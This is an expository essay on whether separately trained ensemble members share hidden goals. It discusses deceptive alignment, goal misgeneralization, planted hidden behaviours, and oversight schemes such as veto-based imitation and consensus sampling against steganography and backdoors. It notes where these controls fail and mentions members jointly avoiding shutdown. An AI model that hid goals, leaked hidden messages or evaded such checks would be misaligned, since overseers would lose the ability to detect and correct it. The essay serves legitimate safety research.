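# Whether models trained the same way share the same hidden goals

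## What are ensemble members, and what would a hidden goal in them be?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of trained models, called members, that together produce one answer, usually by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. Engineers mostly use ensembles to gain accuracy, because members that make different mistakes correct one another. Ensembles also appeal to people who worry about AI safety. If one member developed a dangerous tendency in training, the others might outvote it, or at least disagree with it visibly enough that someone investigates.

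That works for faults that vary from one trained model to the next, but not for faults that every member has. A hidden goal, roughly a tendency to steer towards some outcome that nobody asked for and nobody has noticed, could be either kind. It might appear in one model by chance, or the training method might produce it every time, in which case an ensemble of ten models would be no safer than a single model.

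### How a training run makes a member

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which fix how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes how training sets them. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are wildly wrong. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then takes an example, scores the network's answer, and nudges the weights in whatever direction would have improved the score. After millions or billions of nudges, the network does well on examples like the ones in training. Nobody wrote the resulting program, and several quite different programs would usually have scored just as well.

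Engineers choose the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, the data, the objective and the optimizer. The recipe leaves some things to chance, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data, and a random number generator determines these. The seed is the number that initializes the generator. With a different seed, gradient descent starts from different weights and takes different steps, each of which depends on the one before, so two runs that differ only in their seed practically never end with the same weights.

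Ensemble members with different weights may still behave identically. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Different weights are therefore easy to produce, but an ensemble needs members that behave differently.

People usually build an ensemble in one of four ways. The first, which needs no extra training, is to run several copies of the same weights. Copies of a language model can give different answers, because the software picks each word at random from the model's output probabilities, but every copy has whatever tendencies the weights encode. The second is to take one pretrained model, which has already been through the long, compute-heavy first stage of training on general data, and fine-tune it several times, each time with a new seed or slightly different data. These members are somewhat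 more varied, but they share whatever pretraining put in and fine-tuning left unchanged. The third is to repeat the whole training recipe for each member, starting from random weights with a new seed, which takes the full amount of compute each time. The fourth, which gives the most varied members, is to use models trained with different recipes, perhaps by different companies, although two companies that train on the same public text unintentionally share part of a recipe.

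People use "ensemble" for all four, but a result about fine-tunes is weak evidence about models trained separately from scratch.

### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a classifier's training data contain only red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B. The rules "red things are A" and "round things are A" both fit perfectly. More data of the same sort won't separate them, and neither will a test set of red circles and blue squares. This is underspecification, where several different solutions do equally well on the training data and the tests. The two rules disagree on a red square, which the colour rule labels A and the shape rule labels B, so the classifier's answer there shows which rule it learned. A red square is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour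 et al., 2020) also found underspecification in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

A training recipe's inductive bias, meaning its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, tips training towards one rule or the other. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias with almost the same set-up. Write $X_{ij}$ for an image with colour $i$ and shape $j$, each with $L$ possible values. The training set contains only the matched images, where $i=j$. The test set contains every combination, and the network gets two scores, one with colour as the right answer and one with shape. A network that goes purely by colour gets 100% for colour and $1/L$ for shape, which is 50% with the two colours and two shapes above.

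Their experiment used simple drawn figures in three classes, which a network could tell apart equally well by colour, shape, size or orientation. They trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different random weights. All three kinds relied far more on colour than on any other cue, with a colour score near 100%. In two of the three, the score on every other cue was 33.3%, as expected if the network followed only colour. This strong inductive bias towards colour persisted across random seeds.

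In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) builds an argument about AI risk on an example of this kind, which he takes from Cotra. If you train a network on blue figures of one shape and red figures of another, then swap the colours, he says the network always goes by colour. He applies the example to goals. A model that has the intended goal would behave the same throughout training as a model that has some other goal and behaves well in order to keep it, so you can't tell which one you have by watching them. On his view, you have to ask which one the inductive biases favour. If they favour colour over shape every time, they might be just as consistent about goals.

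Neural networks don't always prefer colour to shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested fifteen image classifiers that had learned from ordinary photographs and differed only in their seeds. All fifteen leaned towards shape, some more than others. In a comment under Hubinger's talk, Alex Turner attributed the supposed preference for colour to the data. He pointed out that engineers often train on small random crops of each picture, and a small crop keeps an object's texture but loses its outline. Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias both matter and that you can't predict the result from either one alone. That seems right, but it gives little reason to expect the members of an ensemble to differ. Members made by retraining share the same data, architecture and optimizer, so they all have whichever of these was responsible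 for the preference.

### What makes something a goal

Sorting pictures by colour is quite different from having a goal. From here on, a hidden goal means a consistent tendency to bring about some outcome that training did not specify and that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar idea, "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

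This definition doesn't require a planner inside the network, though one could define goals so that they do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. In its example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't optimizing for that. The paper distinguishes the objective used in such a search from the "behavioural objective", which is what the system appears from outside to be pursuing.

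The behavioural version is more useful for ensembles because members affect the world through their outputs. If two members push towards the same bad outcome, it hardly matters whether they do so through search or through many well-tuned habits. The drawback is that anything, even a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective if "behave exactly as it does behave" counts as one, so the definition needs a condition that excludes such cases.

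Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have a way of doing this. Take a record $\tau$ of what the system did in some new environment, and compare two explanations of it. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward $R$. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed policy $d$ with no aim. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its possible versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand ($\eta$):

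$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger on average while the designers' intended reward stays low, the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goals are likely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a related measure, based on how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given quantity. Roughly, this measures how likely it is that the system's success was an accident.

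In the best-known example from Langosco and colleagues' paper, an agent plays a video game in which it must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, mostly ignoring the coin.

### Error, shortcut or goal

An ordinary error, a shortcut and a hidden goal can look alike in a single bad output. An ordinary error is a failure of competence. A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training data for the wrong reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, and it learned to use their position in the picture. When position no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy fell to chance. The colour rule is also a shortcut if the designer meant the model to use shape.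 A shortcut can be perfectly consistent, but it only maps a feature to an answer. A model with a hidden goal changes its behaviour as circumstances change in order to reach the same outcome.

Changing the circumstances can help distinguish a hidden goal from a loss of competence or a fixed routine. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper describes an imaginary maze in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and in training every door is red. Suppose the doors are now blue and there are red objects elsewhere in the maze. An agent that blunders into walls has lost its competence, but one that reliably walks to the red objects may have learned a different goal, provided it could have reached the blue door. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise its failure isn't evidence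 about its goals. Another test is to block the usual route, since an agent following a fixed sequence of turns will stop at the barrier, while one with a goal will go around it.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a sharper test from psychology, called reward devaluation. A rat has learned to run to one spot in a maze for water, and the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, it was after the water, but if it keeps going there, it had a habit. Something similar should work on a language model. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending one company's software, which might be an association between words or an attempt to increase that company's sales. An experimenter could tell it that every link on this website bearing the company's name leads to a rival. If the cause is an association, the recommendations would continue, while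 a chatbot trying to increase the company's sales should stop. A change in behaviour is better evidence than no change, because a model may fail to work out what the new information implies.

All of this assumes that someone suspects the right thing. A goal can be hidden because no test has yet separated it from the intended one, as with the coin before anyone moved it, or because the model does not reveal it when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models of the second kind, with planted behaviours ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties. An automated investigator that could only chat with them identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts.

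Some people doubt that any of these tests can establish what a model's goal is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concedes that nobody can yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a system learning a goal, and adds that outside the laboratory a wrong goal will often look like incompetence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and that the observer can design the environments. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness is an objective quantity. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry, and every experiment leaves some finer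 distinction of this kind open.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know a model's real goal, but it is a weaker objection to comparing ensemble members. You can put two models through the same hundred designed situations and see whether they steer the same way without settling what the mouse's goal is.

### How probable is it that the next member has it too?

The recurrence rate $p$ is the probability that one run of a given recipe produces a given hidden goal. If you train one member and find such a goal in it, how likely is another member, trained with a fresh seed, to have the same goal?

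If you already knew $p$, the answer would be $p$, and the first discovery would tell you nothing new. But nobody knows $p$ for a real system, and the discovery is evidence about it. Averaging over the values that $p$ might have had beforehand, the probability is

$$P(\text{second has it}\mid\text{first has it})=\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}.$$

Two extreme cases show how much this matters. In one, you are sure that $p$ is 1% and that runs are independent, so finding the goal in one member leaves the probability for the next at 1%. In the other, you think there is a 1% chance that the recipe produces the goal every time and a 99% chance that it never does, so if one member has the goal, the next certainly does too. Somebody who plans to deploy one model faces the same 1% risk in both cases, but the cases are very different for somebody relying on an ensemble.

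The formula applies when each member is fully retrained. If the members are copies of one model, a hidden goal in one is certain to be in the others. Fine-tunes of one pretrained model share the same pretraining run, so the relevant probability is the one given that particular pretrained model, which could be far from the rate across fresh pretraining runs. If the members were trained with different recipes, there is no single $p$, and the question becomes how much a goal in one system should raise your suspicion of another.

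Rajcic and Søgaard's worry still applies to the phrase "a given hidden goal", because $p$ depends on how finely you describe the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. A screen makes yellow out of red and green light, and some agents found the line mainly by its red component and others by its green. The agents all share a goal if it is described as "heading for the yellow line", but when they were offered a choice between a red line and a green one, those with a preference split about evenly.

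For an ensemble, two goals count as the same if they lead to the same harmful output on the same input. By that standard, even unrelated goals can sometimes count as the same. Bengio and colleagues note that some intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. Two members with quite different goals could therefore still vote together to avoid shutdown.

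## What do averaging and consensus remove, and what do they leave?

Averaging removes some of the members' error and leaves the part they share, and a few lines of algebra give the exact size of each.

### The error of an average

Suppose $M$ members each predict a number for the same input, such as the price of a house, and the correct answer is $y$. Member $i$'s prediction, $f_i$, is random because training is random. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the training data, each prediction has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and any two members' predictions have covariance $c$, which is positive when they tend to deviate from $\mu$ in the same direction. The bias is $b=\mu-y$.

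The expected squared error of the average prediction $\bar f$ splits into its squared bias and its variance:

$$E[(\bar f-y)^2]=b^2+\mathrm{Var}(\bar f).$$

The variance of a sum of $M$ predictions contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, and turning the sum into an average divides everything by $M^2$. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{Mv+M(M-1)c}{M^2}=\frac{v}{M}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)c,$$

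and therefore

$$E[(\bar f-y)^2]=b^2+\frac{v}{M}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)c.$$

Suppose each member has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, and each pair of members has a covariance of 1. A single member has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging five members lowers it to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 2.03. Most of the reduction comes from the first few members, and no number of members gets the error below 2.

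When members are trained on one dataset, their covariance comes from the data. Suppose the dataset happens to include a few houses on one street whose buyers overpaid. Every member will then value that street too highly, whatever its seed. Statisticians count this error as variance rather than bias because another sample of sales would have contained different accidents. But with only one dataset, you can't tell the two apart, and new seeds reduce neither. In the example, the variance of 4 consists of 1 from the accidents of the dataset and 3 from the seed, and averaging removes only the 3.

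Collecting fresh data for every member would reduce the covariance to zero and the floor to 1. Splitting the existing data five ways would also lower the covariance, but each member would learn from a fifth as much data, so its variance would probably go up.

People also use disagreement between ensemble members as a warning that something is wrong. Half the expected squared difference between two members is $v-c$, which is 3 here and doesn't depend on the bias. Raising the bias from 1 to 100 would make the predictions useless without changing how much the members disagree.

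### Five members with the same goal

Squared error is a poor description of a hidden goal, which a member either has or doesn't have. The recurrence rate $p$ is more suitable. Once $p$ is fixed, separate runs of the recipe are independent, like tosses of one bent coin, and the chance that all $K$ members have the goal is $p^K$. Averaging over the values that $p$ might have, as before, gives

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ have it})=E[p^K].$$

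The correct quantity is $E[p^K]$, the average of $p^K$. Estimating $p$ first and then raising the estimate to the power $K$ gives $(E[p])^K$ instead. Because the curve $p^K$ bends upwards, $E[p^K]$ is at least as large as $(E[p])^K$ and can be thousands of times larger.

The table compares three states of belief for an ensemble of five, each with an average $p$ of 0.1. The first two are the extreme cases described earlier, with 10% in place of 1%.

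| Belief about $p$ | All five have the goal | At least three of five have it | The second has it, given that the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is known to be 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0086 | 0.1 |
| $p$ is 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $p$ follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution | 0.0099 | 0.068 | 0.4 |

The Beta distributions are a standard family for unknown probabilities and are easy to calculate with. This one, with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, represents somebody who thinks the recipe is probably fine but isn't sure. It gives about a 46% chance that $p$ is below 1%, and about a 5% chance that $p$ is above one half. The chance that the first member has the goal is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.1. Every member found to have the goal adds 1 to the first parameter, so if the first member has it, the chance for the second is 1.2/3 = 0.4. If each member so far has had the goal, the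 chances for the third, fourth and fifth are 0.55, 0.64 and 0.7. The chance that all five have it is the product of these numbers, 0.0099, which is nearly a thousand times the figure for a known rate of 0.1.

Adding members helps surprisingly little when the rate $p$ is uncertain. With ten members and a known rate of 0.1, the chance that all of them share the goal is one in ten billion. With the Beta distribution, it is still 0.3%. As the ensemble grows, this chance depends more and more on how much probability you give to values of $p$ close to 1, which is the possibility that a worried person has in mind.

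This is the covariance again. If each member scores 1 when it has the goal and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance between two members' scores is $E[p^2]-(E[p])^2$, the variance of the rate $p$. It is 0 when you know the rate, 0.03 for the Beta distribution and 0.09 in the all-or-nothing case. Uncertainty about the recipe acts like the overpriced street in the dataset, because it affects every member at once. The same arithmetic applies when failure probabilities vary from one input to another.

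The parameters 0.2 and 1.8 are only an illustration. But somebody who multiplies 0.1 by itself five times is claiming both that the runs are independent and that $p$ is known.

The middle column of numbers applies to majority voting. Under the Beta distribution, at least three of the five members have the goal 6.8% of the time and can outvote the rest, so voting cuts a 10% risk by only about a third. A rule that let any one member without the goal block a harmful action would fail only when all five had the goal, which happens about 1% of the time.

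### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that gives any credible model a veto of this kind. The program learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, and at every step either acts or hands the decision back to the demonstrator.

It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predicted the action. The program then ranks the models and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each possible action $a$, the program takes the lowest probability that any model $\pi'$ in the top set gives to it:

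$$\pi^{i}(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a).$$

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The program uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the program must choose between transferring some money and doing nothing, and the top set contains two models. One is right about the demonstrator and gives the transfer a probability of 0.001. The other has predicted the demonstrator perfectly so far but now gives the transfer 0.9, because it has some goal that the transfer would serve. If the program averaged the two, it would send the money 45% of the time. If it instead takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, it makes the transfer with probability 0.001, does nothing with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator for help the rest of the time, which is about 90%. The total chance of a transfer, including the small chance that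 the demonstrator orders one when asked, is then about 0.0019.

So the bad model has nearly doubled the risk, and in a single step it can't more than double it. As long as the correct model is in the top set, the program never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, and asking the demonstrator adds at most that same probability again. This holds however many bad models there are, even if they all have the same goal. The program does need at least one model to be right about the demonstrator. If both models in the example had given the transfer 0.9, they would have agreed, and the program would have sent the money nine times out of ten without asking anyone.

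Cohen and colleagues call this assumption realizability. The true demonstrator must be on the list from the beginning and must also stay in the top set. If its prior weight is $w$, the probability that it never drops out is at least $1-\alpha/w$. This lower bound is 99% when $w$ is one in a thousand and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred thousand. To choose $\alpha$, the designers therefore have to estimate the prior weight of a model they can't identify, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on how to do this. They also concede that the list will often not include an exact model of a real person.

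They tried the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation is a set of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent picks each feature with a probability that depends on the client. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. A client quits when it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

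The proofs promise far less than this. One theorem says that the probability of asking goes to zero in the long run, by putting a limit on the expected sum of the cubes of that probability over all steps:

$$E\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For the restaurant problem, assuming that all half a million models started with equal weight, the right-hand side is about $2\times10^{50}$. The paper's main result covers whole sequences of actions, which matters for goals because somebody can do harm through many small steps that each look innocent. It shows that if the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to bring about some disaster, then the imitator is unlikely to do so too. But the limit it sets falls very slowly as the disaster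 gets less likely for the demonstrator. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen announced the work, he says that the bounds could probably be much tighter.

The theorems show that a veto can work in principle, and the restaurant example suggests that it needn't have large drawbacks, at least when the right model is on the list and nobody is trying to exploit the rule.

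### Accepting only what several models might have said

Cohen and colleagues' method needs a person to ask, whereas consensus sampling needs only several generative models and permission to give no answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as steganography, the hiding of a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or picture. Some steganographic schemes provably can't be detected from the output alone.

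A model can report something that a person can't, which is how likely it was to produce a particular output. If one model wrote a picture's data with a secret in mind, it will give that exact picture a much higher probability than other models do. Consensus sampling uses this as follows. Choose one of the $k$ models at random and have it produce a candidate $y$. Get the probability that every model gives to $y$, and sort these from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$. Accept the candidate with probability

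$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)},$$

where $s$ is the number of models you believe to be safe. If the candidate fails, try again with a new one, and after $R$ failures give no answer.

With three models and $s=2$, a candidate is certain to pass if all three give it a probability of 0.01. If the model that generated it gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it one in a billion, its chance of passing is about one in a hundred million.

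The safety guarantee takes only a couple of steps to derive. In any one round, the chance of putting out $y$ is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all $k$ probabilities, times the chance of accepting it. The average of all $k$ cancels, leaving the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over any $s$ models you care to name, including the $s$ safest. Add this up over a set $U$ of harmful outputs and over $R$ rounds, and the total risk is at most

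$$R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U),$$

where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is now the $i$th smallest of the models' probabilities of producing something harmful. Nobody has to know which models are the safe ones, or even which outputs are harmful.

The method therefore needs at least $s$ models to be very safe on the prompt, because $R$ multiplies their risk. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) says that if today's models have perhaps a 5% chance of falling for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), then a guarantee that the risk is at most ten times that isn't very useful. He thinks the method is better suited to things like steganography, which an aligned model should almost never do.

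You could set $s=1$, and then one safe model would be enough for the guarantee. The trouble is that one bad model could also stop the system from ever answering. To limit how often the system abstains, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe, and they need the safe ones to overlap, in the sense of giving similar probabilities to the same outputs. For two models the overlap is

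$$\Delta=\sum_y\min(p_1(y),p_2(y)),$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same thing. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of getting no answer is at most $0.9^R$. To be sure of an answer 99% of the time you would need $R=44$, and would have to accept up to 44 times the average risk of the two safe models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, describes the original as requiring more safe models than unsafe ones. The original does need a safe majority to produce answers, but its limit on harm holds without one.

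Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an open image-generating model, using 30 prompts, each with a fictitious 20-digit credit card number to hide. Two of the three sources generated pictures normally, and the third hid the number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It returned no picture for 37% of the prompts at $R=1$, and returned a picture for every prompt at $R=4$.

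The paper makes clear that this was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third source gave its own picture a probability of 1, making it about as conspicuous as possible. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% for $R$ from 1 to 4. The observed rates were 37%, 23%, 10% and 0%, a reasonable match for 30 prompts. The experiment confirms that the algorithm does what the algebra predicts, but it doesn't test whether separately trained models would overlap enough to be useful.

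Two harmless models may well have little overlap in the texts they would write. They can differ in small habits, such as which punctuation they prefer, and over a long text those differences multiply until neither would have written what the other wrote. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. One way they suggest to increase overlap is to have large models write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the answer. Yes-or-no decisions avoid the problem because two models that agree on the answer also overlap.

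But a shared hidden goal would also pass most easily on yes-or-no decisions. If every member gives "approve the transfer" a probability of 0.95 for the same bad reason, the acceptance ratio is 1 and the answer goes through in the first round. The paper distinguishes backdoors from jailbreaks. A backdoor is a bad behaviour that somebody plants in a model and a particular prompt triggers. To get one past consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant it in more than $k-s$ of the models. Jailbreaks are harder to stop this way, since some of them work on many models, whoever trained them. A hidden goal that arose by chance in one run would be like a backdoor in one model, but one that the recipe produces in every run would be more like a universal jailbreak, and consensus sampling would not stop it.

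Another gap, which concerns goals in particular, is that the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. One response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of secret information, or about 2.3 bits at $R=4$. The credit card numbers in the experiment took 67 bits, so a model would need at least 29 responses to leak one. That is a real obstacle, but it offers little protection if the system answers thousands of questions a day. Kalai and colleagues say that the method doesn't cover harms that arise over several interactions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about sequences does, though its bound is weak.

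Neither design includes a way to obtain good models. Kalai admits this in his talk and says they will have to come from other research.

### Could you get the models by retraining?

In 2021, commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussed this question for Cohen and colleagues' imitator. Inner alignment means making sure that a trained model pursues what it was trained for, so a hidden goal is one kind of inner alignment failure.

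Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, first asked how often the program would have to call for help. He described a case with $N$ decisions and $N$ models, one of them right and the rest treacherous. At every decision, at least one treacherous model objects to the correct action, and at one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the treacherous models recommend the same catastrophe. Since the program can't distinguish an honest objection from a malicious one, it has to ask for help every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the right model. For anything as complicated as a person, $w$ would be extraordinarily small.

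Cohen agreed that the number could be no better than this, and that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case was far-fetched. He argued that in practice most wrong models would make mistakes early, so a single question would eliminate a large share of them.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a rule that would need fewer questions. Suppose that the models are deterministic, every decision is a yes or a no, the malign models together have a prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and the right model has a weight of at least $\delta$. The program follows the answer with more weight if the margin is greater than $\varepsilon$ or if the models are unanimous, and otherwise it asks. The malign models don't have enough weight to make up the margin, so they can't change the decision. The number of questions is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$.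 Christiano accepted this for deterministic people, but said there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the rule useless.

Evan Hubinger, whose talk on deceptive alignment came up earlier, had a different objection. He liked that the method keeps many models and acts only when the true one agrees. But he doubted that anyone would train AI this way, because searching through a huge list of models takes so much more compute than gradient descent. He thought gradient descent roughly finds the single most probable model, and getting from there to a list of the top $N$ seemed very difficult to him.

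Kosoy suggested that you could get something like that list by training an ensemble of models, either by running gradient descent several times from random starting points or by adding noise to the search. Hubinger replied that there was strong evidence that models from the same basic training process behave in highly correlated ways. He connected this to the variance in the bias–variance decomposition, which he said was already low for very large networks and would probably keep falling as they grew.

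If he is right, the members are nearly copies for these purposes, and the all-or-nothing row of the table applies. An ensemble of five would be about as safe as one model. His argument doesn't show that the goal they share would be bad. It also relies on how models vary in their ordinary predictions, whereas a hidden goal might only affect behaviour in situations nobody has tested. We would have to measure how much a new seed changes a model in those situations.

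Kosoy's suggestion has another difficulty, which would remain even if the runs were completely independent. Cohen and colleagues' program goes through a list and uses a model even if its weight is tiny. In the restaurant example, $\alpha$ was set at $10^{-14}$. Retraining instead samples from what the recipe tends to produce, so a rare model is likely to be missed. If a recipe gives a model the hidden goal in 99 runs out of 100, there is a 95% chance that all five members of a five-model ensemble have it. A 99% chance of getting even one member without it would require 459 runs, and you would also need a rule that lets one member overrule the other 458.

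Kosoy also mentioned a way to search deliberately for the missing objection, one of several ideas she described as nowhere near a solution. For each prediction, you would train a second model to give the opposite answer, then compare how long the two models took to train or how large their weights had to be. If the opposite answer was nearly as easy to learn, you would have a reason to ask for help, even if all the models trained in the usual way agreed.

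## Would the preferences built into training lead every run to the same goal?

If a training recipe's inductive bias determines whether a run produces a hidden goal, the result should be much the same in every run. But the result might instead depend on chance events in each run. Hubinger discusses this question as path dependence in his talk on deceptive alignment.

### Does the path matter?

If path dependence is low, similar training runs all reach essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. Training then in effect picks the simplest model that fits the data, and the training recipe determines what counts as simple. If path dependence is high, runs of the same recipe can produce very different models, because what a network learns later builds on what it happened to learn first. Hubinger assumes that every run fits the training data, so both claims are about behaviour outside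 training.

Under low path dependence, the recurrence rate $p$ is close to 0 or 1, because a hidden goal either is or isn't part of the solution the recipe tends to produce. You don't know which, so you are in the all-or-nothing case, where five members are about as risky as one. Under high path dependence, $p$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it could still be close to 1 because runs that take different paths may end up with the same goal.

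In 2022, Hubinger cited evidence both that training runs end up alike and that they diverge. For divergence, he pointed to copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalized very differently, and to reinforcement learning, where the same set-up may learn its task in some runs and fail in others. The reinforcement learning example is weak evidence about goals, because failing to learn a task shows a lack of ability rather than a different goal.

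Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence, the view that different training runs end up with similar models. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm. An audience member pointed out that this stops happening without weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay is part of the training recipe, so it may well make all the runs converge, but runs without it might not. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both views were still plausible, with a continuum between them.

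### Gradient descent as approximate sampling

His other evidence for low path dependence comes from research that compares gradient descent with random sampling. Random sampling here means filling in a network's weights at random, checking whether the network fits the training set $S$, and starting again if it doesn't. This would take impractically long for all but very small networks, but it defines a probability $P_B(f\mid S)$ for each function $f$ that fits the data. The B stands for Bayesian, because Bayes' rule gives this probability if the random weights are the prior. The probability that a run of stochastic gradient descent ends with $f$ is written $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$.

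Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both probabilities for a range of architectures and datasets, using a Gaussian process to approximate $P_B$. They concluded that $P_B$ is the main determinant of $P_{\text{SGD}}$. Smaller differences between the two depended on the training settings.

There was already some theory behind this. Gradient descent estimates each step from a random handful of examples, which adds noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and never changed, then after a long enough run the probability of finding the weights at $\omega$ would be

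$$P(\omega)\propto e^{-C(\omega)/T},$$

where $C$ is the training cost and the "temperature" $T$ rises with the amount of noise. The chance of ending up in a particular valley of the cost is this quantity added up over the whole valley, so a wide valley beats a narrow one of the same depth. Real training noise needn't meet either condition. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tried a direct test, with networks learning a function that has yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Two variants of gradient descent found particular functions about as often as random sampling of well-fitting weights would, although the paper also discusses signs that the two sometimes diverge.

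Hubinger took Mingard and colleagues' work to mean that gradient descent's path mostly doesn't matter. Even if that's true, different runs can end in different places. Suppose that 30% of the random networks that fit the data have a certain hidden goal. If gradient descent imitates random sampling perfectly, it will produce the goal in 30% of runs, and all five members of an ensemble will have it only 0.24% of the time. In that case, $p$ is a fixed property of the training recipe that you could in principle calculate, and it can have any value.

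Still, there is a reason to expect extreme values. Hubinger measures the advantage of deceptive models in bits. If they outweigh the good ones by $2^k$ to 1, he says we are $k$ bits underwater, and under random sampling

$$p=\frac{2^k}{1+2^k}.$$

$p$ lies between 1% and 99% only if $k$ is between about −6.6 and 6.6 bits. In the comments on the talk, Hubinger said he would be pretty surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction, for almost any way of training. Nobody has measured such a gap, but if gaps typically run to hundreds of bits, $p$ is practically 0 or 1.

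He also suggested in the talk that "ensembling or something" might be enough if we were only 10 bits underwater. At 10 bits, about one run in a thousand gives a good model, so an ensemble would need about a thousand members to get one. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be likely to produce one.

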